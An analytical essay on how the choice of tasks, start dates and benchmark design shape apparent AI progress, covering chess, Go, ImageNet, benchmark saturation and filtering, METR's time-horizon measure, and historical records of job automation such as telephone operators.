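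Even the final StarCraft date depends on the rules the program plays under. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) mostly agrees with complaints that AlphaStar won because it controlled the game faster and more accurately than any person could. DeepMind later limited a new version to 22 actions every five seconds and made it move the camera as people do. According to Gamepressure's *AI Among Top StarCraft 2 Players*, that version still outperformed 99.8% of players.

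ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, programs had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories each photograph belonged to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the beginner level at 81%, the median accuracy of five people who tried the task for the study. The expert level is the 5.1% error rate of one person who had practised on a few hundred images. Hardly anyone labels ImageNet photographs competitively, so nobody knows how well a talented and dedicated person would do.

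The measured time to human-level image recognition depends as much on the starting date as on the human standard. AI Impacts counts at least 17 years to expert level, starting in 1998 with LeNet, an early image-recognition network. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project on the same question, starts with the first ImageNet contest in 2010 and counts only seven years, even though it uses a stricter final standard, half the human error rate.

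### When people started watching

Chess and draughts do not fit the late-interest model well, because people followed them from the start. Samuel's draughts program appeared on television when it could beat little more than novices. AI Impacts counts 20 mentions of chess in Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1975 Turing Award lecture. Deep Blue's 1997 match sold out a studio of about 500 seats for all six games, but by then chess had been a standard test of machine intelligence for decades.

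Early attention can also exaggerate how far machines have come. In 1962 Samuel's program beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM's research newsletter called a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. But Nealey first won the state title in 1966, and he never played in the major national events.

Chess programs improved at about the same rate before and after the public saw a milestone. The best program's rating rose by about 43 Elo points a year from 1957 to 2006. It rose by about 47 a year from 2006 to July 2020, when it was 3558, even though programs could already beat the human champion. Growth on the Swedish list may have slowed since then, as Adrien (2024) reports a top rating of 3586 in the list's latest ranking.

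ImageNet fits the model more closely. Its creators introduced the database in a conference poster in 2009. Russakovsky (2014) describes 2012 as a turning point, when AlexNet, a large neural network, won the ImageNet contest. In 2011 only two teams had entered the contest's new event for locating an object in a picture as well as naming it. Russakovsky reports that more than fifty institutions took part over the first five years, though that total does not show how many joined after AlexNet. Anyone who began watching in 2012 missed at least 14 years of earlier work and saw programs go, in three years, from beating casual human labellers to beating a practised one.

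### Computer Go, step by step

Beginners at Go start at a grade of 30 kyu and work down to 1 kyu, then move to 1 dan and work up. When unequal players meet, the weaker one may place several extra stones on the board before the game starts. This handicap lets us compare a program with much stronger people.

computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses public games between people and leading programs since 1989. It treats one amateur grade as worth one handicap stone and puts a top professional at about amateur 9 dan. On that scale there are 38 steps between a complete beginner and a top professional.

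At the end of 1997 the leading Go program, Handtalk, played three young Taiwanese players of about 6 dan who were training to become professionals. Each gave Handtalk an 11-stone handicap. It won two of the three games, so the site places it near 6 kyu. In 2012 the program Zen beat the professional Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone handicap, which puts it between 5 and 6 dan by the same conversion. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 with no handicap.

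| Year | Program | Approximate grade | Steps climbed, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Handtalk | 6 kyu | 24 |
| 2012 | Zen | 5 to 6 dan | 34 to 35 |
| 2016 | AlphaGo | 9 dan or better | 38 |

Programs had therefore covered about nine-tenths of the range of playing strength four years before most people heard of computer Go. The remaining tenth may well have been the hardest, so developers may have done less than nine-tenths of the work by then.

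Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* quotes an earlier description of what appears to be the same Handtalk event, in which the program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone start. The child was a far better player than almost any adult, and Handtalk was already nearly two-thirds of the way up the ladder. Without that context, programs seem to have gone from losing to children to beating the world's best in twenty years.

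AlphaGo's victory in 2016 surprised experts, either because the program really had leapt ahead or because they had not been following progress in Go. Their expectations beforehand varied. In January 2015, Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, wrote that Go programs were "not yet superhuman, but getting close". Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, had guessed in 2014 that beating a top professional would take perhaps another ten years. Coulom knew the subject as well as anyone, so inattention can't explain his estimate.

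In handicap games, programs gained about 10.5 stones between Handtalk's games and Zen's, a little over 14 years apart, or roughly 0.74 stones a year. At that rate, they would have made up the remaining 3.5 stones in just under five years and drawn level with top professionals around the end of 2016. AlphaGo's victory came less than a year before that. The projection is weak evidence because it rests on only two results, and choosing other games would change the date. Still, it suggests that the timing of the victory was broadly consistent with the long record.

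AlphaGo's lead over other programs was more of a jump. Go programs played each other on a public server called CGOS, and *CGOS max rating graph* (Yamashita, 2020) describes slow progress there from 2006 to 2012 and a big rise in 2016. The slow progress came after the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many games from it, partly at random. Programs had adopted deep neural networks before the big rise. The server was down between 2012 and 2015, so the graph can't show how much of the rise happened in those years.

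Money also accounts for some of the jump. According to computer-go.info, programs at an event in November 2014 ran on laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips in its match of October 2015. The site also reports that large companies began to put significant resources into Go programs in early 2016, and probably earlier in private. Late interest in a task can therefore speed up progress on it. The public missed most of the improvement in Go programs, but the last part, which a large company funded, was also unusually fast.

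### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts has also looked for sudden jumps across the history of technology. Its researchers extend the earlier trend in some measure, such as the longest bridge span, and calculate how many years ahead of that trend each new record came. AI Impacts (2015), a page that the group updated until 2021, covers 38 trends. Twelve contained at least one jump of more than a century that remained under different ways of drawing the trend.

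That share is high because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Discover reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples. They describe their result as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. Because the selection favoured jumps, it is more significant that neither of the AI trends they completed, chess ratings and ImageNet errors, had a jump of even ten years.

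The chess result is fairly solid. Ratings on the Swedish list rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, except in 2008, when the association introduced faster computers and a strong new program at the same time and ratings jumped by four years' worth of progress.

The ImageNet result is much less certain. The best error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011, from 28.2% to 25.8%. AlexNet then cut it by 9.4 points to 16.4% in a single year. At the earlier rate, that would have taken nearly four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts it four years ahead using the logarithm of the error rate and six using the reciprocal. All three estimates depend on the difference between the 2010 and 2011 results. If the 2011 winner had made one more error per hundred images, the first estimate would have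 been more than six years.

Go is missing from the completed cases, although AlphaGo is the AI event that people most often describe as a leap.

One of the largest jumps in the collection shows how gradual progress can look sudden. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about 350 years ahead of the earlier trend in crossing speed. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they could not appear in a record of Atlantic crossings until they could fly that far. Similarly, when people follow only contests against champions, a program may improve for decades without affecting the record, then enter it at the top.

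### The width of the human range

How sudden progress looks also depends on the gap between poor and excellent human performance. If people start to notice when machines reach beginner level, a wider gap means they see machines improve for longer before matching the best humans.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues that the range of human intelligence is narrow. As Slate Star Codex explains his view, the gap between an average person and Einstein is trivial next to the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee, both in brain structure and in the amount of evolution required. An AI system that took decades to reach the level of a chimpanzee might then go from average human to genius almost overnight. Grace replies that, in the game records, machines took decades to go from beginner to champion.

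The essay considers several ways to reconcile the two. One is that chess may be like the sums in Moravec's example of the clerk, with beginners using very little of their brain's power and experts having learned to use more. This explanation fits driving less well, because driving relies on the evolutionarily old skills of seeing and moving, yet self-driving cars still seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers when the essay appeared. Another is that machines may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their average stays within the human range for a long time. The essay describes it as odd that the average would fall there so often.

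It leans towards a third explanation, that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the differences among humans are large. This would make Grace's slow crossings normal. But it would also mean that evolution increased intelligence enormously in a short time, which suggests that intelligence might be easy to scale up once the right design exists.

Grace's figures show that the width of the human range in chess does not by itself determine how long a machine takes to cross it. She estimates that chess programs gain 30 to 60 Elo points each time their hardware doubles in power. At that rate, the roughly 2,080 points between a beginner and the human record would take 35 to 70 doublings. If computing power doubles every two years, 49 years provide only about 25 doublings, so better programming must account for much of the progress. By what Grace calls a very rough calculation, a human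 brain might gain about 300 points from doubling in size. A machine that scaled like that would cross the same range in seven doublings, or about 14 years.

Differences in practice also complicate the comparison. A reader of Grace's essay pointed out that chess champions are talented and extremely well trained, so the chess range may mostly measure training. The reader added that people may choose to compete at games like chess because practice helps so much. The ImageNet results are consistent with this. Few people train at the task, the human scores are closer together, and machines went from the lower to the higher in three years. If people competed at ImageNet professionally, the human range might be wider and machines might have taken longer to cross it.

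The game records are therefore good evidence against the claim that machines always pass quickly through the range of human performance. They are weaker evidence about tasks that people don't train for competitively, which include most paid work.

### Which tasks have long records

A long performance record needs a scale that stays the same for decades and people willing to keep score, and competitive games have both. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance* lists studies of chess, Go, draughts, StarCraft and the diagnosis of diabetic eye disease from photographs. No one kept a comparable rating list for the machines that sort letters or connect telephone calls.

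Even where people keep performance records, they may not test programs across the whole range of human skill. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* found that poker programs had played almost exclusively against professionals and other programs, so there was little evidence of when they surpassed an ordinary player. It chose 1997 as the year programs became better than the average player at one form of poker and 2015 as the year a program appeared that nobody could beat, a gap of 18 years.

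A reader of Slate Star Codex noticed a related selection effect. People hold contests between humans and machines only in tasks where both have a chance of winning, so there are none in compiling spreadsheets. Tasks that machines mastered within a year or two of the first attempt would seldom inspire a series of matches, so a collection of long contests will overrepresent tasks in which machines moved slowly through the range of human ability.

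AI Impacts introduced the opposite bias by asking for histories of skills "where machines have surpassed humans", which excludes every skill where they have not, however long ago the first attempt was. We can't say which bias is larger, because nobody has counted the tasks that each one excludes.

Researchers sometimes choose to study a field because it has made a lot of progress. Grace's 2013 study of improvements in algorithms included mixed integer programming, a method for problems such as scheduling in which some quantities must be whole numbers. AI Impacts later noted that mixed integer programming had come to attention "after the fact due to performance improvements", and that progress on other optimisation problems had been less consistent. The long record for mixed integer programming is accurate, but it would give too high an estimate of how fast algorithms improve in general.

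## Benchmarks: how test makers choose tasks

Benchmarks cover many more kinds of work than the games with long records, and most current claims about the speed of AI progress are based on them. Chess existed for centuries before anyone wrote a program to play it, but researchers design a benchmark around the systems available at the time, because they need a test that separates one system from another.

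Researchers can't use a task to compare systems if every system scores zero on it or every system succeeds. In the simplest statistical model of exams, a question gives *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about a test taker's ability, where *p* is the taker's chance of answering correctly. This is 0.25 when the chance is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 1% or 99%, so a researcher would need about 25 questions at those extremes to learn as much as from one question with a 50% chance.

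Career incentives in research have the same effect. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, quote the computer scientist Benjamin Recht's remark that machine learning "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible", meaning goals that people can approach through many small, measurable gains. Researchers can't show such gains on a benchmark where every system scores zero.

The start date of a benchmark is therefore a better guide to when a task became tractable than to when people began working on it. Stanford researchers released SQuAD, a test of questions about Wikipedia passages, in 2016, and programs matched the human score on it within about two years. But Wendy Lehnert's program QUALM was answering questions about short stories in 1977, though it could handle only a narrow range of them. A record that starts in 2016 leaves out the decades of slow progress after QUALM.

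Test makers also remove tasks that have become too easy. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, revised its test of factual knowledge by dropping the questions that most models could answer. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists more than a dozen retired tests, including some that were prominent only a year or two earlier.

Some benchmarks do use easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 prompts that people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The top five models got 96% to 98% of them right on a single try. When a model had to succeed consistently across a family of four closely related prompts, the average fell to 85.8%, so stricter scoring made the test informative again. But the researchers chose prompts partly for "shock value", meaning how surprising it would be for a leading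 model to fail, so the results can't show how common such failures are among easy tasks in general.

### The human-level chart

A widely reproduced chart shows AI passing human level on one benchmark after another. Each new line seems to climb faster than the last, and some of the later ones are almost vertical. The lines cover skills such as reading handwriting, transcribing speech, labelling images and understanding text. Douwe Kiela and colleagues at the company Contextual AI drew the best-known version for *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), and Our World in Data and the graphics site Voronoi have also published versions.

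Each line starts from the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. The chart sets that score at 0% and human performance at 100%. If *b* is the starting score, *h* the human score and *s* a later score, then

$$\text{height on the chart} = 100 \times \frac{s-b}{h-b}$$

On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks from 2019, AI systems started at about 71 points, and people scored about 90. The chart stretches this 19-point gap to its full height, as it would an 80-point gap.

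As in the late-interest example, a line can be steeper because machines improve faster or because the record starts closer to human level. Suppose an early test starts with machines 80 points below people and gaining 4 points a year, so they need 20 years to catch up. A later test starts with machines 20 points below and gaining 10 points a year, so they need two. The second line is ten times as steep, but machines improved only 2.5 times as fast. The remaining factor of four comes from starting closer.

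Alex Wang and colleagues built SuperGLUE because systems had caught up with people on an earlier benchmark, GLUE, about a year after its release. By their own account, they looked for tasks that were beyond the best systems but that most college-educated English speakers could do, and they used a recent leading model as the baseline. Systems passed the human score on SuperGLUE in about 20 months.

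It is harder to say how much of the steepening across the whole chart comes from such choices, because points on different tests are not equivalent. One of the oldest lines is for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. By 1998 the best programs misread fewer than 1% of the digits, compared with an estimated 0.2% for people, and closing that gap took about 15 years. Some early tests started close to human level, and the last fraction of a point can take longer to gain than the first fifty points. The starting date can also be arbitrary, as it is for ImageNet.

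Many tests never get onto the chart. Each line needs a human score, and *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that these scores are often unavailable or inconsistently measured. Each line also needs enough people to keep submitting results. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes how some benchmarks attract many entries early on, which encourages more people to use them, while others fall out of use. Tests on which nobody made progress are less likely to become popular enough to plot.

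Censoring can make the lines look steeper even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. Suppose that in every period, machines take two years to reach human level on a third of new benchmarks, five years on another third and fifteen years on the rest. If someone in 2024 averages these times for the benchmarks that machines have passed, those from 2000 average a little over seven years. Those from 2020 average two years, because machines have passed only the two-year ones. Progress seems more than three times as fast because the average leaves out the slower benchmarks from 2020.

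### Evidence that progress did speed up

The mathematics benchmark MATH provides some of the best evidence that the speed-up is partly real. Scale AI quotes MATH's creator, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the best model scored less than 10% when he released it in 2021, and that few people predicted scores above 90% three years later. A change in the choice of tests can't explain a rise of 80 points on one test. But people cite MATH because its scores rose so fast, so it shows that rapid progress is possible but not that it is typical.

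Developers built specialised programs for most of the older benchmarks, and a program that read digits could not transcribe speech. Artificial Analysis now runs the same general-purpose models on nine tests that range from office work to research physics. If test makers chose tasks that AI could almost do already, that could explain a series of quick successes, but not why one system can do so many of the tasks.

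New tests are also harder in absolute terms. MNIST tested whether programs could read digits, which a young child can do, while recent tests contain questions that only specialists can answer. If machines had improved at a constant rate on a fixed scale of difficulty, harder tests should have taken them longer, unless the starting gaps had shrunk a lot. Nobody has measured all these benchmarks on one agreed scale back to the 1990s, so a reasonable reading of the chart is that progress accelerated, but by less than the slopes suggest.

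### Filtering against current models

Some test makers choose questions that current models get wrong. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level academic questions from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain that they tried each proposed question on leading language models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. The rules were slightly looser for multiple-choice questions, to allow for lucky guesses.

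Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's public leaderboard, reports more than 70,000 submissions, of which 13,000 passed this filter and went on to human reviewers. The filter removed about four-fifths of the submissions. Some contributors may have rewritten a question several times until the models failed, so the rejected questions are not a fair sample of expert questions either. But the low first scores show how models did on the questions that passed the filter, and are much weaker evidence of how they would do on questions that experts had written without it.

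A small example shows how this kind of filter affects scores. Of 1,000 candidate questions, models A and B would each answer 700 correctly, though not exactly the same 700, and model C would answer 800 correctly. The test makers try every question on model A and keep only the 300 that it gets wrong.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Correct among the 300 kept | Score on the filtered test |
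|---|---|---|---|
| A (used as the filter) | 70% | 0 | 0% |
| B (equally good) | 70% | 140 | 47% |
| C (slightly better) | 80% | 180 | 60% |

If C is the next model to come out, the record shows a leap from 0% to 60%, although the real gain was 10 points. Most of that leap would have appeared with B, even though B is no better than A. Between B and C, neither of which was used for filtering, the filtered test shows a gain of 13 points, close to the real 10.

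Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of Humanity's Last Exam in *Benchmarking is Broken*, arguing that its design unfairly penalises the models used as filters and gives any new model an artificial advantage. The exam's first scores suggest that the advantage was smaller than in the table. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8%, according to an online summary, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). All three served as filters. DeepSeek-R1, which was roughly as capable as o1 but was not a filter, scored 8.5%. Most questions were accepted only if several models all got them wrong, so few were included merely because of one model's particular weakness.

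Phan and colleagues describe the low scores as a significant gap between models and "the expert human frontier". That comparison overstates what any one person can do, because nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the exam, each in their own field, and none of them could answer more than a small part of it.

Scores on the exam have since risen from single figures to as high as 54.8% on Scale Labs' leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 5.5 has 46.1%. This rise, in under two years, is too large for filtering to explain. However, the questions have been public since early 2025, and Scale Labs doesn't report scores on the private set it holds back to detect models trained on the answers. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. These scores aren't directly comparable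 with those on the original exam because the questions differ.

In September 2026 the exam's makers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones in a continually updated version. An unchanged model would then score lower, so a record that ignored the replacement would err in the opposite direction and understate progress.

Removing easy questions also widens the gaps between models. The second version of CritPt, a test of research-level physics, has 70 questions. Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of them, leaving out the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models also solve the other 30, their scores on the full set would be about 84% and 78%, a gap of six points instead of eleven. Leaving out the easy questions is useful for ranking the two models, but misleading about how much of the physics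 each can do.

### How the choice of tasks picks the winner

Dehghani and colleagues tested how much a ranking depends on which tasks a benchmark's makers include. They took the scores of about 55 language models on SuperGLUE's eight tasks and recalculated the average for different combinations of tasks. There are 70 ways to choose four tasks out of eight, and six different models came first in at least one of them. Almost 60 of the 70 combinations gave different top threes. The developer of any of the six models could therefore have presented it as the best by choosing which four tasks to report.

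The models in that analysis were mostly variants of similar designs with similar scores, so small changes could easily reorder them. The study is strong evidence that the choice of tasks affects which model ranks best, but it does not show that this choice could make a decade of progress look like stagnation. Rankings also vary by task among the far more capable models of 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Artificial Analysis's overall index, but six different models lead at least one of its nine tests.

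Rankings affect which methods researchers continue to develop. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of neural networks, which lost attention in the late 1990s and early 2000s to support vector machines, which looked stronger on the benchmarks of the time. Neural networks became dominant only after researchers had more data and faster chips. If the benchmarks had favoured neural networks earlier, some of the milestones of the 2010s might have come sooner, though there is no way to check.

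Some test makers openly choose tasks where they expect AI to matter. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers eleven fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, finance and law, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. It argues that anyone tracking the best models should look at the work where those models will have the most impact. A follow-up, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), says that rival tests are wrong to choose fields by their share of the economy.

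The test makers' choice of tasks suits their stated purpose, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how much of all work machines can do. It is unclear whether such an estimate would be too high or too low. They picked fields where AI is valuable, which should favour the models, but they also picked difficult tasks, and the best model scored only 12% when the test came out.

### How quickly benchmarks fill up

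The broadest study of saturation is *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), in which Simon Ott and colleagues collected data on 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing. A large fraction moved quickly towards near-saturation, and many others were never widely used. Progress on particular tasks often came in unpredictable bursts. The study gives a more balanced picture than the human-level chart because it includes neglected benchmarks as well as famous ones, but it still covers only tasks for which someone built a benchmark.

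Akhtar and colleagues studied 60 language benchmarks more closely. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. To measure this, they compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)^2\right]$$

Here *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>5</sub> are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference. The index *S* is near 1 when that difference is small compared with SE. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

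The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate uncertainty. To stop very large tests from dominating the results, they treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88% on 2,500 questions. Treated as 50 questions, the test gets a saturation index of about 0.90 (very high). With all 2,500 counted, the index is about 0.006 (very low). They report that fewer than a fifth of the benchmarks stay in the same category when they count every question, although the order of the benchmarks changes little. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of saturated benchmarks.

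The index also rises when the top models cluster at a low score, so a high value may mean that they have all stopped improving rather than mastered the task.

Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to be sure. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks (54.5% of those over five years old, compared with 42.9% of those under two), though the trend was not statistically significant. Expert-written tests tended to take longer to saturate than others of similar age.

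The way Akhtar and colleagues picked the 60 benchmarks probably affects these results. Benchmarks taken from developers' reports had to appear in at least five reports, and every benchmark needed a reasonably current leaderboard. Developers may stop reporting a test once all their models score about the same, which would leave too few saturated benchmarks in the sample. The same rules exclude tests that people abandoned because nobody could make progress on them.

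### Tasks that software can score

Most benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to check. Humanity's Last Exam (Phan et al.) required every question to have a known, unambiguous answer that could be graded automatically. This rule makes it possible to test dozens of models on thousands of questions, but excludes most of what experts do, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

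Developers have what Narayanan calls verifiers for tasks with checkable answers, so a benchmark made up of these tasks tests models on the work where they have had the most useful practice. But automatic scoring can also make models look worse than they are. Akhtar and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that some programming tests rejected working solutions.

METR's "time horizon" measure is open to the same bias. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of the tasks involved software, and programs could score nearly all of them. The agents did not have to deal with other people or with surroundings that changed as they worked.

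To check how far this might mislead, METR's researchers rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether a mistake is irreversible. The average task had about three, and none had more than eight. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between nine and fifteen. Models did worse on the messier tasks even after allowing for length, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. This is some evidence that the trend isn't limited to tidy tasks, though even the messier tasks were tidy compared with ordinary research.

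A second METR study in 2025 compared automatic scoring with human judgement. Its researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but human reviewers found none of the passing work ready to merge. Typical faults were missing documentation, too few new tests and untidy code.

Models have improved since then, and some test makers now try to score these qualities too. FrontierCode 2.0 grades an agent on whether a project's maintainer would accept its changes, and Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, passing 46% of 132 tasks. The two results don't form a trend, because the tasks differ and FrontierCode uses automatic tests and an AI judge instead of human reviewers. Even so, a leading model that often passes such a check is very different from one whose work reviewers always sent back.

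Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. There is good reason to expect a gap, because open-ended work lacks verifiers. METR's messiness results fit a gap but not a growing one, at least up to early 2025.

It is hard to measure whether the gap has grown since, because open-ended tasks by definition have no agreed score. Tasks also move from the open-ended group to the verifiable one when someone finds a way to grade them, as FrontierCode tries to do with code review, and the easiest to grade will tend to move first. Suppose models would score 40, 30, 20 and 10 on four open-ended tasks, and someone builds a test for the first. The average for the open-ended group then falls from 25 to 20, although no model has become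 worse.

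## Records that cover all jobs, not only those in the news

Benchmark makers choose tasks with AI systems in mind. Government statisticians list jobs for other reasons, such as counting the workforce or advising people on careers, and did so long before electronic computers existed. A researcher can take one of these lists and follow every job on it to see which ones machines took over. News coverage doesn't decide which jobs are on the list, though it may still affect how people describe them.

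Most writing on automation starts from examples. In 2022 an article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics collected 27 occupations that widely cited works had described as vulnerable to robots and AI. They were mostly large and familiar, such as cashiers, truck drivers and lawyers. The median occupation on the list had about 635,000 jobs in 2019, compared with about 54,000 for the median US occupation. Employment in the group grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly faster than the 6.6% growth across all jobs. Within the group, the number of telemarketers fell by half and the number of interpreters and translators rose by half, so a writer could have chosen examples from the list to illustrate either steep job losses or rapid growth.

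Employment figures can't show how much of the work machines do. An occupation may shrink because customers lose interest, or grow because machines have made its product cheaper. Ratings of automation itself are a more direct measure.

### Automation ratings for 832 kinds of job

O\*NET, the US government's occupational database, includes expert ratings of how automated each job is. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, used 1,505 of these ratings, covering 832 job types between 1999 and 2019. They tried to predict the ratings from pay, the number of people employed, two published measures of vulnerability to automation, and 251 other job features.

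Pay, employment and the vulnerability measures together had an *R*² of about 0.15, meaning that they accounted for about 15% of the variation in ratings. The best 25 O\*NET features reached about 0.55, and adding the first group to them helped very little. The strongest single predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of the work. *Automation As Colonization Wave* (Hanson, 2019) lists repeating the same tasks and working indoors in a controlled environment among the other useful predictors. Jobs that involve creative thinking, variety or physical closeness to other people tended to be less automated.

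If a new kind of automation had begun during those twenty years, different features should have started to predict which jobs were automated, or the average rating should have risen. Scholl and Hanson found neither, but they did find that the jobs themselves had become about a third of a standard deviation more suitable for automation. Hanson compares this to settlers clearing land next to existing farms. Once a machine does one task, the materials and information it passes on are more standardised, which makes the next task easier to automate even if the technology stays the same.

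The high *R*² overstates how well the model can forecast. A job whose pace depends on equipment is already built around a machine, so the best predictor partly describes the outcome. Choosing the best 25 features out of 251 also tends to inflate *R*².

A more serious problem is that the experts' standards may have drifted. If people expect more from machines each year, a job can keep the same rating while machines do more of it. Hanson acknowledges in a 2019 summary, *Automation*, that automation may have "increased greatly" if standards drifted. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) reports a correlation of 0.45 between the ratings and the share of workers in each occupation who use computers. This correlation supports using the ratings to compare jobs, but not to compare years.

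The original data also end before large language models reached most offices. In a May 2025 note added to Hanson's 2020 post *No Recent Automation Revolution*, Scholl reports that five more years of data made little difference. Many employers had barely begun to use language models by then, so the result is little evidence about 2025 and 2026. In the original post, Hanson complained that the paper had received no media attention while predictions of upheaval still made headlines. This is only one paper, but its neglect is what we would expect if editors prefer news of change to news of continuity.

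### What became of the occupations of 1950

Bessen traced the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010. Because the Census Bureau merges occupations that become too small, he checked every occupation that had been renamed or absorbed into a broader category. He could attribute only one disappearance largely to automation, that of elevator operators. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, another 32 occupations disappeared because demand fell, and five because their technology became obsolete. Boarding-house keepers are an example of the first group and telegraph operators of the second.

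Commentators sometimes cite this count as evidence that automation does little. Bessen draws a different conclusion, that those sixty years saw extensive automation and almost all of it was partial. His test is a demanding one, since an occupation counts only if machines take over everything in it. If there are *N* occupations with *k* tasks each, and machines take over each task independently with probability *q*, then

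$$\text{expected number of occupations fully automated} = N q^k$$

O\*NET lists roughly 20 tasks per occupation. If there were 271 occupations of 20 tasks each, and tasks were automated independently of one another, machines could take over three-quarters of all tasks and we would still expect fewer than one occupation to disappear. The true share was probably lower, because tasks in the same job tend to become automatable together, as with Hanson's settlers, which would make complete automation more common than this calculation implies. Still, a count of one is compatible with a very wide range of estimates of how much work machines took over.

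Much of the change in work happens under job titles that stay the same. *Within Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do* (Freeman, Ganguli and Handel, 2020) found that most of the change in Americans' work between 2005 and 2015 took place within occupations rather than through people moving between them. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* describes how the economist David Autor traced tasks that entered or left job descriptions between 1977 and 2018. Proofreaders lost simple tasks such as spell-checking and gained more expert ones, and their wages rose while their numbers fell. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) argue that automation's effect on workers depends on whether the remaining tasks need more expertise or less.

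Partial automation can even increase employment. Bessen reports that machines took over 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth in the nineteenth century, and the number of weavers grew because cheaper cloth sold so much better. In his other well-known example, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of full-time-equivalent tellers rose by 2% a year after 2000. Teller numbers have since fallen steeply as customers moved to banking by phone, so the conclusion drawn from a single occupation can depend on the year in which the data end.

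### Telephone operators and radiologists

Bessen's total excludes telephone operators because some still exist. Yet the automation of their work was among the largest in history. In the early 1920s AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, was the country's largest employer, and about half of its staff were operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, estimate that operators made up around 2% of all working women in 1920. After a city changed to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators there fell by 50% to 80%.

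Feigenbaum and Gross went through more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find out when each city switched to dial telephones, and found that local papers nearly always covered the change, partly because readers were curious about the displaced operators. Ten years later, those operators were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid work or out of work. Younger women found other jobs, many as secretaries or in restaurants, and their overall employment did not fall. Most people no longer think of the episode when they think of automation, because it was forgotten despite the newspaper coverage.

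Engineers needed two or three years to prepare a telephone exchange for mechanical switching, but the changeover took only a few minutes, so to residents the operators' work seemed to vanish overnight. Across the network, the change took most of a century. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) date the invention of mechanical switching to 1889, AT&T's first dial exchange to 1919 and its last conversion, on an island off California, to 1978. Dial telephones made up 32% of the company's network in 1930 and 60% in 1940.

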